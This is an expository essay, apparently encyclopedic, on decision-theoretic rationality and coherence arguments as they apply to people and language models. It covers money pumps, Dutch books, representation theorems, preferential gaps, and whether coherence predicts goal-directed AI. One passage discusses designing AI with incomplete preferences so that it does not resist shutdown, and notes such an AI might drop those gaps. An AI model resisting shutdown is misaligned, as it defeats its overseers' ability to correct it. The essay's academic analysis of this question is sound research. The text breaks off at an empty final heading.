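# Rationality and coherence of artificial agents compared with human decision making

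## What it means for an agent to be rational or coherent

Rationality and coherence are standards for judging how an agent decides. An agent is anything that takes in information and acts on it, such as a person, a firm, a chess program, or a language model, which is a program that has learned from a large body of text to produce text. Instrumental rationality means choosing the actions that best serve one's own aims, given one's beliefs. Coherence means that an agent's preferences, or the probabilities it assigns, are consistent with one another. Philosophers, economists and statisticians have developed exact versions of both standards in decision theory. Psychologists have long used these standards to test people, and in the last few years researchers have begun to give the same tests to language models.

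An agent that chooses differently when offered the same options twice is not necessarily irrational, and the explanation may differ between a person and a language model. Suppose a person can choose between a 70% chance of $100 and a 50% chance of $150, with nothing if the gamble fails. She takes the first, then takes the second when offered the same pair an hour later. She may find the gambles equally good, in which case either choice suits her, or she may have made a mistake once. A language model asked the same question in two separate conversations may also give different answers. Its software picks each word partly at random, and the second conversation contains no record of the first. Whether the person or the model made an error depends on what they prefer, and in the model's case also on what counts as the agent.

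### Preference, utility and expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) defines preferring one option to another as considering it more desirable or choice-worthy. Most philosophers think of a preference as a judgment that explains a choice. Many economists instead use revealed preference, which an observer infers from what the agent chooses. The economists' notion is easier to apply to a machine because it leaves open whether the machine judges anything.

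A utility function gives each outcome a number, with higher numbers for preferred outcomes. Showing how much better one outcome is than another, and not just their order, requires a way to measure utility. Frank Ramsey suggested one in 1926, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern took it up in the 1940s. On a scale where $0 has a utility of 0 and $150 has a utility of 1, a person's utility for $100 is the chance of getting $150, with nothing otherwise, that she considers exactly as good as $100 for certain. If that chance is three quarters, her utility for $100 is 0.75.

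Expected utility is the sum of the values of an action's possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. For the person in the example:

- 70% chance of $100: 0.7 × 0.75 + 0.3 × 0 = 0.525
- 50% chance of $150: 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

A person who assigns a utility of 0 to $0, 1 to $150, and 0.8 to $100 gets more expected utility from a 70% chance of $100 than from a 50% chance of $150, although the average payoff is lower ($70 against $75). She is averse to risk, which is not a mistake. Someone who values every dollar equally would assign $100 a utility of 2/3. The first gamble would then have an expected utility of 0.467 and the second 0.5, so they would be right to take the second. If the utility of $100 were 5/7, the gambles would be equally good, and a person could switch between them without loss. A single choice is therefore very weak evidence about instrumental rationality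 unless we know something about the chooser's utilities.

The zero and the unit of the scale are arbitrary, so it makes no sense to claim from these numbers alone that a model values $100 more than a person does. Two agents with identical preferences may still differ in how much the outcomes matter to them, and the numbers would not reflect that difference.

### The four conditions, and the rules for probabilities

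Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an observer can describe an agent as maximizing expected utility exactly when its preferences over gambles meet four conditions.

Completeness requires that, of any two options, the agent prefers one or is exactly indifferent. This is plausible for investment portfolios, but less so for the encyclopedia entry's example of a choice between two more people learning to read and two more people living to sixty. If preference just means choice, the condition holds automatically because the agent has to pick something, so an experiment that forces an answer cannot test it. In *Benchmarking the Rationality of AI Decision Making Using the Transitivity Axiom*, Song, Jennings and Davis-Stober (2025) restricted each model to a single token, roughly one word or symbol, naming the gamble it preferred, so the models could not answer "neither".

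Transitivity requires that an agent who prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C. Song and colleagues reused five gambles that the psychologist Amos Tversky devised in 1969. The gambles range from a 7/24 chance of $5.00 to an 11/24 chance of $4.00, and each step adds 1/24 to the chance of winning and takes 25 cents off the prize. A person might ignore a 1/24 difference in the odds and choose the larger prize, so he would prefer each gamble to the next one in the series. If he then noticed the 4/24 difference between the first and last gambles, he might choose the $4.00 gamble for its better odds. His preferences would form a cycle, which violates transitivity, and a trader could in principle exploit them (a money pump).

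Continuity requires that if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, some probabilistic mixture of A and C is exactly as good as B. This means that a small enough chance of any outcome, however bad, can be worth taking. Many people say they wouldn't accept any risk of death for $10, but they would presumably cross a street to pick up a $10 bill.

Independence requires that an agent's preference between two options stay the same when each is mixed with the same third option. If the agent prefers A to B, it should also prefer "A on heads, a holiday on tails" to "B on heads, a holiday on tails", whatever it thinks of the holiday. People often break this condition in choices that the economist Maurice Allais made famous, and many do not think they have been foolish.

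An agent that violates one of the four conditions may be making a mistake, or the condition may be too strong. Expected utility is the prevailing theory of instrumental rationality, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), but it faces major challenges: infinite or unbounded value, goods that may not be comparable, imprecise probabilities, and kinds of risk aversion that the theory cannot accommodate.

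Beliefs have their own rules of coherence. Suppose an agent assigns a number, its degree of belief, to each of a set of possibilities, exactly one of which must be true. The numbers cannot be negative and must sum to 1, and the number for a broader claim must equal the sum of the numbers for the possibilities it covers. A forecaster who gives rain 0.75 and no rain 0.30 breaks these rules, and a bookmaker could offer her a set of bets (a Dutch book) that would lose her money whatever the weather. Most Bayesians, the philosophers and statisticians who treat degrees of belief as probabilities, add a rule for learning. When evidence excludes a possibility, its number drops to zero and the others grow in proportion until they sum to 1 again. For example, an agent that assigns 0.5 to rain, 0.3 to cloud and 0.2 to sun, and then learns that there will be no sun, should move to 0.625 for rain and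 0.375 for cloud.

### Five uses of the word "rational"

Writers use "rational" to mean at least five things: consistent preferences, consistent probabilities, accurate beliefs, effective pursuit of a goal, and the best use of limited computation. Song and his co-authors use the first meaning, calling a decision process rational if some utility function describes its responses. Others combine several meanings. *LLM Consumer Behavior Theory* (Reusens, Goethals and Martens, 2026) adopts four requirements for a rational agent: grounding in information, logical consistency, indifference to irrelevant context, and preferences that can be ordered. Grounding concerns the agent's relation to the world, while the other three concern how its outputs relate to one another. A model could satisfy the first and fail the other three, or the reverse, so calling it "not fully rational" doesn't show which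 requirements it failed.

An agent can easily be coherent without being accurate. A forecaster who gives probability 0.999 to a falsehood and 0.001 to its negation is coherent, because her numbers sum to 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* explains that, on the subjective Bayesian view, any coherent set of starting beliefs is permissible. (Outright certainty in the falsehood, 1 against 0, also obeys the three rules above, though Bayesians disagree about whether coherence allows certainty in claims that could have been otherwise.) A second forecaster, who gives 0.95 to the truth and 0.10 to its negation, is incoherent because his numbers sum to 1.05, yet he is far closer to the facts. Measured by the sum of squared distances from the truth, the first forecaster's error is about 2 and the second's is 0.0125.

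The second forecaster would still have scored slightly better, however the facts turned out, if he had given the coherent probabilities 0.925 and 0.075. Some Bayesians base their argument for the probability rules on results like this. But the improvement is tiny compared with the gap between the two forecasters. Coherence guarantees that no other set of numbers scores better in every possible case, but coherent probabilities can still be far from the truth.

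Having consistent preferences is also different from succeeding at a goal. Someone who is saving for a house and always takes the gamble with the lowest average payoff is consistent, since one could describe him as maximizing a utility that falls as money rises, but he will not get the house. Conversely, an agent can succeed without being consistent. A strong chess player may choose different moves in the same position on different days, and may even prefer move A to B, B to C and C to A. She will still beat a more consistent beginner who always advances the leftmost pawn that can move.

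The remaining sense of rationality allows for the time that thinking takes. In *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* (1995), Russell and Subramanian argued that perfect rationality, which demands the action with the highest expected utility at every instant, is a standard that no real system can meet outside trivial environments. Working out the best action takes time, and the situation can change in the meantime. A chess program that searches every line to the end will choose the right move, but it may take 10⁵⁰ times too long. Making the program optimize its own deliberation does not help much, because deciding what to think about also takes time. Russell and Subramanian proposed ranking whole programs instead of single actions. For a given machine, range of situations and way of scoring results, the bounded-optimal program is the one with the highest expected score among those the machine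 can run.

In one of their worked examples, a machine has three procedures for reaching a decision. The quickest takes 2 seconds and yields a decision worth 0.2, the middle one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slowest takes 7 seconds for 0.7. The slowest is best when there is no deadline, but this changes if a deadline is equally likely to fall at any moment in the next 10 seconds. In another of their examples, a mail-sorting machine, the next letter sets the deadline. The slowest procedure finishes in time only 30% of the time, so its expected value is 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21. The middle one finishes half the time, for an expected value of 0.25, which is also the value of running all three in order of speed. A program that uses the middle procedure is therefore better than one that uses the slowest, though an observer who judged only the quality of its decisions would wrongly rate it lower.

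The designer sets the score in this framework, and the program need not represent it. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's utility function instead summarizes the agent's own preferences. A claim that a machine "maximizes utility" can refer to either the score or the utility function. A machine that does very well on its designer's score may have no coherent preferences of its own.

### One answer, one run, or many

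When the system is a language model, researchers also have to decide whether to treat a single answer, a single run, or the distribution over many runs as the agent. A single answer can be right or wrong, but there are no other answers outside it for it to be inconsistent with. A run is one conversation or one task from start to finish. It contains many choices, and the model can take earlier ones into account when making later ones. The distribution over many runs describes how often the model gives each answer to the same question. Most tests of coherence concern this distribution. Song and his co-authors, for instance, reset the random seed before every trial so that no choice could influence another.

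People vary too. *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory*, a 2023 paper on models of choice, reports *Calibration of Quantum Decision Theory* (2023)

 that a person who meets a nearly identical choice again often picks differently. Such a change need not be an error. In the experiment behind *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), people saw every decision problem five times, and their reversals often came from indifference between the options. Economists handle this variation with a random utility model, in which each option has a fixed value plus random noise and the agent takes the higher total.

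Transitivity can then be defined in more than one way for a distribution of answers, and Song and his co-authors test two definitions. Under the first, the majority answers must be transitive. Under the second, the answers must be ones that could come from an agent that draws a fresh transitive ranking each time. Suppose a model ranks three gambles A-B-C on a third of occasions, B-C-A on another third and C-A-B on the rest. It then picks A over B, B over C and C over A two thirds of the time each. This model passes the second test because every ranking is transitive, but it fails the first because the majority choices form a cycle. A model that picks A over B and B over C 90% of the time each, but A over C only 60% of the time, passes the first test and fails the second. At least 80% of its rankings would have to put A above B and B above C, so it would have to pick A over C at least 80%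 of the time.

The same problem affects comparisons with people. *Robust Testing Of the Allais Paradox By Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026) distinguishes randomness that arises because people choose differently from each other from randomness that arises because one agent chooses differently on repetition. In *Mind the (DH) Gap!*, Ge, Zhang and Vorobeychik (2026) gave the same gambles to 20 language models and 360 people. They asked each model every question ten times and treated the people as one pool. A 70/30 split in a model's answers shows that its choices vary on repetition, but the same split in the pool could arise from differences in taste even if each person always chose the same way.

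### Three yardsticks

Researchers compare a model's choices with a formal standard, with human subjects, or with the model's own other answers. Ge and colleagues use all three. Their formal standard is an agent that maximizes average payoff in dollars, which is stricter than expected utility. The risk-averse woman with the 70% gamble satisfies all four conditions but would still depart from this standard. A model that chooses like people does not necessarily meet the standard either. The correlation between the human pool and the payoff maximizer was only 0.14, though Ge and colleagues think this likely reflects their selection of gambles on which people stray furthest from the theory.

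To check whether a model's answers are consistent with each other, researchers vary things that should not matter, such as the order of the gambles, and measure how much the choice rates change. If a model takes a gamble 90% of the time when it comes first and 30% of the time when it comes second, the rates differ by 0.6, so its order consistency on that pair is 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. The measure does not depend on which gamble is better, so it can be used when nobody knows the right answer. It also means that a model that always took the worse gamble, regardless of order, would score a perfect 1.

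## What the coherence theorems prove

An inconsistent agent can end up paying for its inconsistency. The coherence argument turns this observation into a claim about what very capable AI systems will be like. Steve Omohundro, a computer scientist, put forward a version in 2007, and Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017) is a widely read introduction. The philosopher Elliott Thornley, who thinks the argument fails, lays it out in *There are no coherence theorems* (2023) in roughly these steps:

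- Mathematical theorems show that an agent will pursue dominated strategies unless one can represent it as maximizing expected utility. A dominated strategy is a course of action that leaves the agent worse off, by its own preferences, than another it could have taken.
- Sufficiently capable artificial agents will not pursue dominated strategies.
- So one will be able to represent sufficiently capable artificial agents as maximizing expected utility.

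Yudkowsky himself expects only that a very capable machine will look to people, at least approximately, as if it had probabilities and a utility function. Perfect coherence usually takes too much computation, but if such a machine still had some circular preferences, people probably wouldn't notice them.

The machine would not need to contain anything like a table of utilities. Yudkowsky gives the example of Robert, a hospital administrator with $100 million to spend, who cares only about how many lives he saves. A liver transplant costs $1 million and saves one life, while a dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three. If Robert pays for the transplant when the hospital could still use ten more dialysis machines, he gives up thirty lives to save one. Once he has removed every mistake of this kind, an observer can describe him as putting a single price on a life (leaving aside options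 too large for his budget), even if he finds that idea repugnant.

The argument can also start without a quantity to maximize like Robert's. Alice likes both apples and oranges, but nobody knows how much she likes one compared with the other. She starts with 8 apples and 1 orange, trades the 8 apples for 2 oranges, then trades one orange for 2 apples and another for 3. She ends with 5 apples and 1 orange, three apples fewer than she started with, so she is worse off whatever an orange is worth to her. No fixed exchange rate fits her trades, because she gave four apples for each orange she got, then gave up one orange for two apples and another for three.

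### Money pumps

The simplest inconsistency in preferences is a cycle. Suppose a customer prefers onion pizza to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion, each strongly enough to pay $1 for the swap. She is holding a slice of mushroom. A trader offers her pineapple for $1, and she accepts. She then pays him $1 to swap pineapple for onion, and another $1 to swap onion for mushroom. She now has the slice she started with and $3 less than if she had refused every offer, and the trader can begin again.

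The pump works only if she does not look ahead. The philosopher Johan Gustafsson shows in *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022) that it fails against someone who knows all the offers in advance, because she can reason backward from the last one. If she were holding onion when the trader offered mushroom, she would accept, so taking the onion would leave her with mushroom and $3 less. She would rather stop at pineapple, so she buys it for $1, refuses the onion, and ends up with something she prefers to what she had.

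Gustafsson then constructs a pump that works on people who do look ahead. The customer now starts with onion, and the trading stops as soon as she accepts something. The trader makes these offers in order:

1. Pay $1 and keep the onion.
2. Swap the onion for pineapple, free of charge.
3. Swap the onion for mushroom, free of charge.

If only the mushroom offer remained, she would take it, because she prefers mushroom to onion. When the trader offers pineapple, she is therefore choosing between pineapple and mushroom, and she takes the pineapple. So at the start she is choosing between pineapple and onion with $1 less. She prefers the onion even at that price, so she pays. She could have kept the same slice for nothing by refusing everything, and she knew this when she paid. Gustafsson extends the scheme so that the victim loses more than $1 million, provided that small sums of money do not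 alter her preferences along the way.

Even this version is an argument rather than a theorem, because it rests on premises that someone could reject. One is that a person who prefers X to Y will always pay some small amount for X. Another, which Gustafsson calls Decision-Tree Separability, is that the rational choice at any point depends only on what the agent can still reach, not on what it has already passed up. The rest of the debate is largely about this second premise.

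A critic might also say that an onion slice the agent has paid for needlessly is a different, worse outcome than the same slice bought under other circumstances. She could then prefer onion to pineapple in general and still refuse to pay. Gustafsson answers that if people could divide outcomes this finely whenever they liked, no sequence of choices would count as inconsistent. He counts two outcomes as different only if a rational agent may care about the difference.

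He is also arguing about what rationality requires, and he considers preferences irrational if they would lead to exploitation in even one possible situation, however unlikely. An agent with cyclic preferences may lose nothing if it never meets a trader who exploits them. A prediction about real machines therefore depends heavily on how often such situations arise.

### Dutch books

The corresponding argument about beliefs uses bets. A forecaster gives both rain and no rain a probability of 0.6. If she treats these numbers as fair prices, she will pay $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it rains and $0.60 for a ticket worth $1 if it doesn't. A bookmaker sells her both for $1.20. Exactly one ticket pays out, so she gets $1 back and loses $0.20 whatever the weather. If she had given each possibility 0.4, the bookmaker would have bought both tickets from her for $0.80 and collected $1. He can guarantee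 a profit unless her two prices sum to $1.

Bruno de Finetti, an Italian statistician, proved the general result in the 1930s. If an agent will buy or sell any bet at the price it states, someone can make a Dutch book against it, meaning a set of bets that guarantees it a loss, if and only if its prices break the rules of probability.

The rule for conditional probability follows in the same way. Suppose the forecaster assigns a probability of 0.6 to rain, 0.7 to a flood if it rains, and only 0.2 to rain and a flood together. The last number should be 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42. Yudkowsky works out that, with prices like these, a bookmaker should sell her ten tickets on rain and ten on a flood if it rains, and buy ten from her on rain and a flood together. Each winning ticket pays $1, and the bookmaker refunds the flood tickets if it stays dry. She loses $4 if it stays dry and $1 if it rains, whether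 or not there is a flood.

| Weather | Profit on rain tickets | Profit on flood-if-rain tickets | Profit on combined tickets | Bookmaker's total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | $6 | $0 | −$2 | $4 |
| Rain, no flood | −$4 | $7 | −$2 | $1 |
| Rain and a flood | −$4 | −$3 | $8 | $1 |

Few people would offer to buy and sell at the same price, though, and Yudkowsky concedes that it would be a bad idea in practice. Someone who knows more about the weather could choose which side of the bet to take. A more careful forecaster might buy a ticket on rain for at most $0.40 and sell one for at least $0.60, with the same limits for no rain. Nobody can make a Dutch book against her, because if she buys both tickets she pays at most $0.80 and gets $1, and if she sells both she receives at least $1.20 and pays $1. But she has no single probability for rain. De Finetti's theorem assumes, rather than proves,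 that an agent has one fair price for every bet.

De Finetti also found a version of the argument without a bookmaker. It rests on the result from the previous section that, for any incoherent set of numbers, some coherent set scores better whatever happens. This version removes the worry about odd betting habits, but it still assumes that the forecaster states exact numbers and that squared distance from the truth is a good measure of error.

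Both versions concern only beliefs. A forecaster's probabilities can obey every rule of probability while her preferences about pizza are circular. To get from coherent beliefs to maximizing expected utility, the coherence argument also needs theorems about preferences.

### What the representation theorems assume

Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, described in the previous section, is the best known of these. It takes the probabilities in each gamble as given and contains nothing about losing money or dominated strategies. The theorem assumes completeness as one of its four conditions, so it cannot be a reason to think that an agent will have complete preferences.

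In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem that does not require the probabilities to be given in advance. It starts from an agent's preferences between acts, where an act gives some outcome for each way the world might turn out. If an agent would rather win $100 if it rains than if it doesn't, it evidently considers rain more likely. If an agent's preferences meet Savage's conditions, they together determine both a set of probabilities and a utility function, and the agent always prefers the act with the higher expected utility. His conditions also include completeness and transitivity, and dominated strategies don't appear in his theorem either.

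Abraham Wald's complete class theorem, from the 1940s, concerns dominated decision rules. A decision rule tells an agent what to do after each possible observation. One rule dominates another if it does at least as well in every possible state of the world and better in some. Under certain mathematical conditions, any undominated rule maximizes expected utility for some assignment of probabilities to the states. Conversely, a rule that maximizes expected utility is undominated if every state has a positive probability. Yudkowsky calls the theorem the real argument for expected utility, but admits that he doesn't know how to reduce it to a simple demonstration. He says of his own examples, "Nothing we're walking through here is really a coherence theorem per se".

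An example shows why the theorem's conditions are necessary. An agent can bet on rain, bet against rain, or stay out. A winning bet gains 2 units of utility, a losing bet costs 1, and staying out yields 0. Neither bet dominates staying out, since each could lose. But staying out doesn't maximize expected utility for any probability of rain. If that probability is *p*, betting on rain has an expected utility of 3*p* − 1 and betting against it has 2 − 3*p*. These sum to 1, so at least one of them is 0.5 or more. The theorem applies only if the agent can also toss a coin to decide which bet to make. The coin toss has an expected utility of 0.5 whether or not it rains, so it dominates staying out.

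Valuing the coin toss at 0.5 in each case requires averaging the agent's gains and losses over heads and tails, so the theorem assumes that the agent already has utilities and already averages them when it knows the chances. It also assumes complete and transitive preferences, because it gives every result a number. Wald proved that an undominated agent also acts as if it had probabilities for the states of the world.

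### The dispute over completeness

Thornley concludes that no theorem establishes the first step of the coherence argument. Dutch book theorems constrain only beliefs, von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem do not concern losses, and Wald's theorem applies only to agents whose preferences are already complete.

An agent's preferences are incomplete if it has a preferential gap, a lack of preference between two options that remains when one of them is slightly improved. Thornley's example is a choice between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album. Someone may prefer neither, even after a dollar is added to the egg. If she were indifferent, as she would be between two pots of ten dollars, she would prefer whichever option had the extra dollar. Bales, Cohen and Handfield (2013), in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*, observe that such gaps are everywhere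 in ordinary life, and they argue for revising decision theory so that it can advise people who have them.

Repeated choices can show that the person neither prefers one item nor is indifferent between them, although economists who define preference by choice might argue that one or the other must be true because she has to take something. Suppose she sometimes takes the egg and sometimes the album, and continues to do so when the egg comes with a dollar, but always takes the egg with a dollar over the egg alone. If the album had the same utility as both the egg and the egg with a dollar, the dollar would be worth nothing to her, but her choice between the two egg options shows that she values it.

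The money pump against incomplete preferences uses three options: the egg (A), the egg minus a dollar (A-minus), and the album (B). The agent prefers A to A-minus, but has a gap between B and each of them. It starts with A, and a trader offers to swap it for B. The agent has no preference between the two, so it may accept. The trader then offers A-minus for B, and the agent may accept again for the same reason. If it makes both trades, it ends up with A-minus when it could have kept A, which is a sure loss.

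But the agent's preferences don't require it to accept both trades. Thornley proposes a policy of never choosing an option worse than one the agent has already turned down. After the agent trades A for B, this policy rules out A-minus, so the agent keeps B. It loses nothing by refusing, because it doesn't prefer A-minus to B.

Thornley shows that the policy never makes an agent act against its preferences, as long as its strict preferences are transitive, it knows which trades are coming, and it can reason backward from them. Suppose an agent has turned down X and must now choose between Y and Z. The policy could force it to act against a preference only if it ruled out Y for being worse than X, and Z were even worse than Y. Both remaining options would then be worse than X, so an agent that foresaw this would not have turned down X.

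Gustafsson had already accepted that a pump is weak if the victim can refuse, so he designed one that, given his premises, leaves an agent with a gap no choice. The agent starts with the egg, and the trading again stops when it accepts an offer. The offers are, in order, to pay $1 and keep the egg, to pay $2 and keep the egg, to swap the egg for the album, and to swap the egg for the album minus $1.

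Again the agent reasons from the end:

- Between the egg and the album minus $1 it has a gap, so it might take either.
- When the trader offers the album, refusing could lead to the album minus $1, which is worse, and could lead to nothing it prefers to the album. A cautious agent takes the album.
- When the trader offers the egg for $2, the alternative is therefore the album. The agent has a gap here too, and might pay the $2.
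- When the trader offers the egg for $1, refusing could therefore cost it $2 and could bring nothing it prefers. The agent pays $1 for an egg it could have kept for free.

Thornley's policy also defeats this pump. An agent that has refused to pay $1 will not later pay $2, and an agent that has refused the album will not later take the album minus $1. The agent can safely refuse to pay anything, and will end up with either the egg or the album. The disagreement is therefore about Decision-Tree Separability. Gustafsson holds that once A is no longer available, having turned it down is a sunk cost that a rational agent ignores, whereas the policy requires the agent to remember it. A capable machine could presumably do so, since remembering protects it from sure losses without making it give up anything it prefers. If it can, the pump gives little reason to expect such a machine to have complete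 preferences, even if Gustafsson is right about what rationality requires.

Defenders of the coherence argument have several replies. One is that "coherence theorem" can be defined more widely. Arbital's *Coherence theorems*, a page on a website that explains mathematics and AI safety, uses the term both for results that connect incoherence to dominated strategies and for results that match a set of consistency conditions to a mathematical structure. By this definition, the theorems of von Neumann and Morgenstern and of Savage are coherence theorems. The definition is reasonable, but it does not help the argument, which needs a theorem that incoherent agents pursue dominated strategies. Another reply is that Wald's theorem shows this for agents with complete and transitive preferences, so writers have merely left out a condition. Thornley answers that completeness and transitivity are a large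 part of what the argument is supposed to establish.

A more substantial reply is that an agent with gaps in its preferences would do better, by its own standards, if it filled them. John Wentworth and David Lorell's *Why Not Subagents?* (2023) makes this case with two people who must agree on a pizza. John prefers pepperoni to mushroom to anchovy, and David prefers anchovy to pepperoni to mushroom. They accept a trade only if both prefer it. Together they prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but they have no preference between anchovy and either of the others. So they refuse to trade mushroom for anchovy, because John objects, or anchovy for pepperoni, because David objects.

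Suppose that half the time the two people hold mushroom and are offered anchovy, and half the time they hold anchovy and are offered pepperoni. If they refuse every trade, they end up with mushroom or anchovy, each half the time. If they sign a contract to accept both trades, they end up with anchovy or pepperoni, each half the time. The contract leaves the chance of anchovy unchanged and replaces mushroom with pepperoni, which they both prefer. If pepperoni were offered more often, they could accept only some of those offers, chosen at random, to keep the chance of anchovy the same. Wentworth and Lorell argue that any agent with this kind of gap in its preferences has a similar reason to commit itself to more complete ones. They present the argument as a sketch, not a rigorous proof, and point out that it may fail if the two people expect different offers.

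In the discussion of *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the trading rule causes the loss, not the gaps in the agent's preferences. An agent that foresees the chance to trade mushroom for anchovy and then anchovy for pepperoni can make both trades without a contract. He proposed a more general rule, the Caprice Rule, under which an agent with gaps makes such trades and also refuses to end up with something worse than what it gave up. An agent that cannot look ahead will miss the pepperoni, but it won't know that it missed anything, so it has no reason to change its preferences. Its designer might have a reason to change them, but that would be a different argument from the one that capable agents will correct themselves.

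Wentworth objected that an agent can look ahead and still not know which trades it will be offered. It might accept anchovy hoping to trade it for pepperoni, and never be offered that trade. Thornley answers that the agent can treat the uncertain future as a gamble. Suppose there is a 50% chance that someone will later offer pepperoni for anchovy, and the agent would accept. Then taking anchovy now is a gamble with even chances of pepperoni and anchovy, and the agent can compare that gamble with mushroom. If it prefers one, it takes that one, and if it has a preferential gap between them, it may take either. The choice may turn out badly, but this can also happen to an agent with complete preferences, for example if it declines a lottery ticket that turns out to win.

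A commitment may not help much with such luck anyway. In another of Thornley's examples, an agent has a gap between A and B. Either choosing B would lead to an offer of an improved A, or choosing A would lead to an offer of an improved B. The two possibilities are equally likely, and the agent cannot tell which is true. It has a 50% chance of missing the improvement whether it always chooses A, always chooses B or chooses at random. Committing to one option reduces the risk only if one kind of offer is more likely. If the probabilities are 60% and 40%, the right commitment lowers the chance of missing out from 50% to 40%.

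One objection in the same discussion is that the Caprice Rule still completes an agent's preferences, only slowly. Each time the agent chooses between options with a preferential gap between them, the choice restricts what it can do later, much as a new preference would. Thornley grants this but says the agent's preferences would be complete only after it had faced a wide enough range of choices, which might take very long or never happen. More damagingly, he also concedes that an agent with a gap between A and B may not mind acquiring a preference for one of them, since it would then choose something it doesn't currently disprefer. Thornley calls this a serious limitation because he hopes to use preferential gaps to build AI systems that don't resist being shut down, and those systems might have no reason to keep the gaps.

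The philosopher Sami Petersen later formalized a choice rule for agents with incomplete preferences and proved that it keeps them from pursuing dominated strategies, so such agents can avoid sure losses. His result holds regardless of how large or complex the sequence of choices is, which answers much of Wentworth's complaint that the examples were too small to be realistic. The proof does not address whether an agent's preferences would stay incomplete if the agent could change them itself or if training changed them.

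### Independence and resolute choice

Gustafsson's money-pump arguments for full transitivity, independence and continuity depend on the agent's preferences being complete, though his argument against cyclic preferences does not. The argument for independence faces a further difficulty even if completeness is granted.

Suppose an agent prefers a sure $1 million to a 90% chance of $5 million, but prefers a 45% chance of $5 million to a 50% chance of $1 million. (Allais's choices have a similar pattern.) The second pair of options is the first pair preceded by a coin toss that leaves the agent with nothing on heads. On a scale where getting nothing has a utility of 0 and getting $5 million has a utility of 1, the first preference implies that the utility of $1 million is above 0.9 and the second implies that it is below 0.9, so no utility function fits both.

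Yudkowsky turns this into a money pump with a switch that determines whether the agent will get the sure million or the 90% gamble if the coin lands tails. The switch starts at the sure million. Before the toss, the agent pays a penny to move it to the gamble. If the coin lands tails, the agent now prefers the sure million and pays another penny to move the switch back.

An agent that looks ahead won't pay the first penny, because it knows that it would only switch back. But the trader can still exploit it with a different sequence of offers. Suppose the switch starts at the gamble, and the trader offers to lock it there for $1. If the agent refuses and the coin lands tails, the trader will offer to move the switch to the million for free. The agent knows that it would accept, so refusing the lock amounts to choosing a 50% chance of $1 million. It prefers a 45% chance of $5 million, even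 with $1 less, so it pays for the lock. It could have kept the same gamble for free by refusing both offers.

This pump assumes that after tails, the agent will consider only what is still possible and ignore both its earlier plan and what would have happened on heads. This is Decision-Tree Separability again. In 1988 the economist Peter Hammond showed that if an agent always carries out its plans, and its choice at each point depends only on what is still possible, its preferences must satisfy independence. An agent can therefore violate independence and still carry out its plans if something other than the remaining possibilities affects its choice.

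The philosopher Edward McClennen defended this option in 1990 and called it resolute choice. A resolute agent compares whole plans before the coin toss, chooses the best one, and sticks to it. In the example, it plans to leave the switch at the gamble, so when the coin lands tails and the trader offers the sure million, it refuses. It doesn't need the lock and pays nothing, although its preferences still violate independence.

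Gustafsson rejects resolute choice. After tails, the resolute agent turns down the sure million, which it prefers and can have for free, because of a plan it made when heads was still possible. Defenders can say that an agent able to keep to its plans is better off than one that has to pay to lock in its choices. But the resolute agent acts against a preference it has at that moment, which Thornley's policy for preferential gaps never requires. The case for ignoring what is no longer possible is therefore stronger for independence than for completeness. Someone could reasonably accept the money pump for independence while rejecting the one for completeness.

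Gustafsson claims only that his argument for continuity is almost a money pump. A person who would not accept any risk of death for $10 might pay a great deal for tiny reductions in risk, but each payment makes her a little safer, so she isn't paying for nothing.

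## Whether the theorems predict how artificial agents will behave

Money pumps and Dutch books show only what an inconsistent agent could lose in certain situations, whoever is right about completeness. To predict how machines will behave, we also need a reason to think that someone or something will remove their inconsistencies, and a way to tell whether a machine is inconsistent.

### A utility function for a twitching robot

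In 2018 Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, objected that calling a machine an expected utility maximizer excludes no behaviour. His example is a robot that just twitches. A utility function defined over the robot's whole history can assign 1 at each moment if the robot makes the twitch it in fact makes, and 0 if it does anything else. The robot always gets the highest possible score, so it maximizes this function. The same construction works for a machine that always picks the option labelled "A".

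An agent that seems to have fallen for a money pump may also be coherent, because its preferences may depend on the time. In *Will AI avoid exploitation?* (2025), Adam Bales describes an agent that swaps an apple for a banana, the banana for a carrot and the carrot for an apple, paying a penny each time. Perhaps it values a banana most at the first moment, a carrot at the second and an apple at the third. People have preferences of this kind all the time. Katja Grace observes in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021) that someone who pays to fly to Paris and then pays to fly home has not been cheated.

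The theorems do rule out some behavior once we specify what the preferences are about. If the fruit trader cares only about which fruit it ends up with and how many pennies it has left, and prefers more pennies to fewer, then its three trades are a loss and no utility function makes them optimal. Shah accepts this, but he thinks the conclusion that a machine has goals comes mostly from the added assumption, because anyone who assumes that a machine cares about outcomes in the world has already assumed that it has goals. He points out that in a world without uncertainty, von Neumann and Morgenstern's conditions require little more than a transitive ranking of outcomes, and it would be strange if we could infer from transitivity alone that a machine was dangerous.

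Defenders of the coherence argument can reply that the assumption is safe for machines people actually build. Developers train many systems by reinforcement learning, in which a program scores the results of a system's behaviour and strengthens whatever led to high scores. Trading in circles will usually score worse than a strategy that keeps its money, so training tends to eliminate it, even though it would count as rational under some utility function. I think this describes the incentive correctly, but it is a claim about training, not a consequence of the theorems, and it covers only the results that the program scores.

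*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a reply to Shah, takes a position in between. It grants that every object maximizes some utility function, but holds that if modelling an agent this way is a good idea, the agent's behaviour will seem goal-directed, at least to the modeller. The twitching robot fits this well. An observer would have to know every twitch in advance to write down its utility function, and would then have no use for the function. With a strong chess program, even a weak player who assumes that it prefers winning can predict how the game will end, though not the moves.

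### Who would correct an inconsistency

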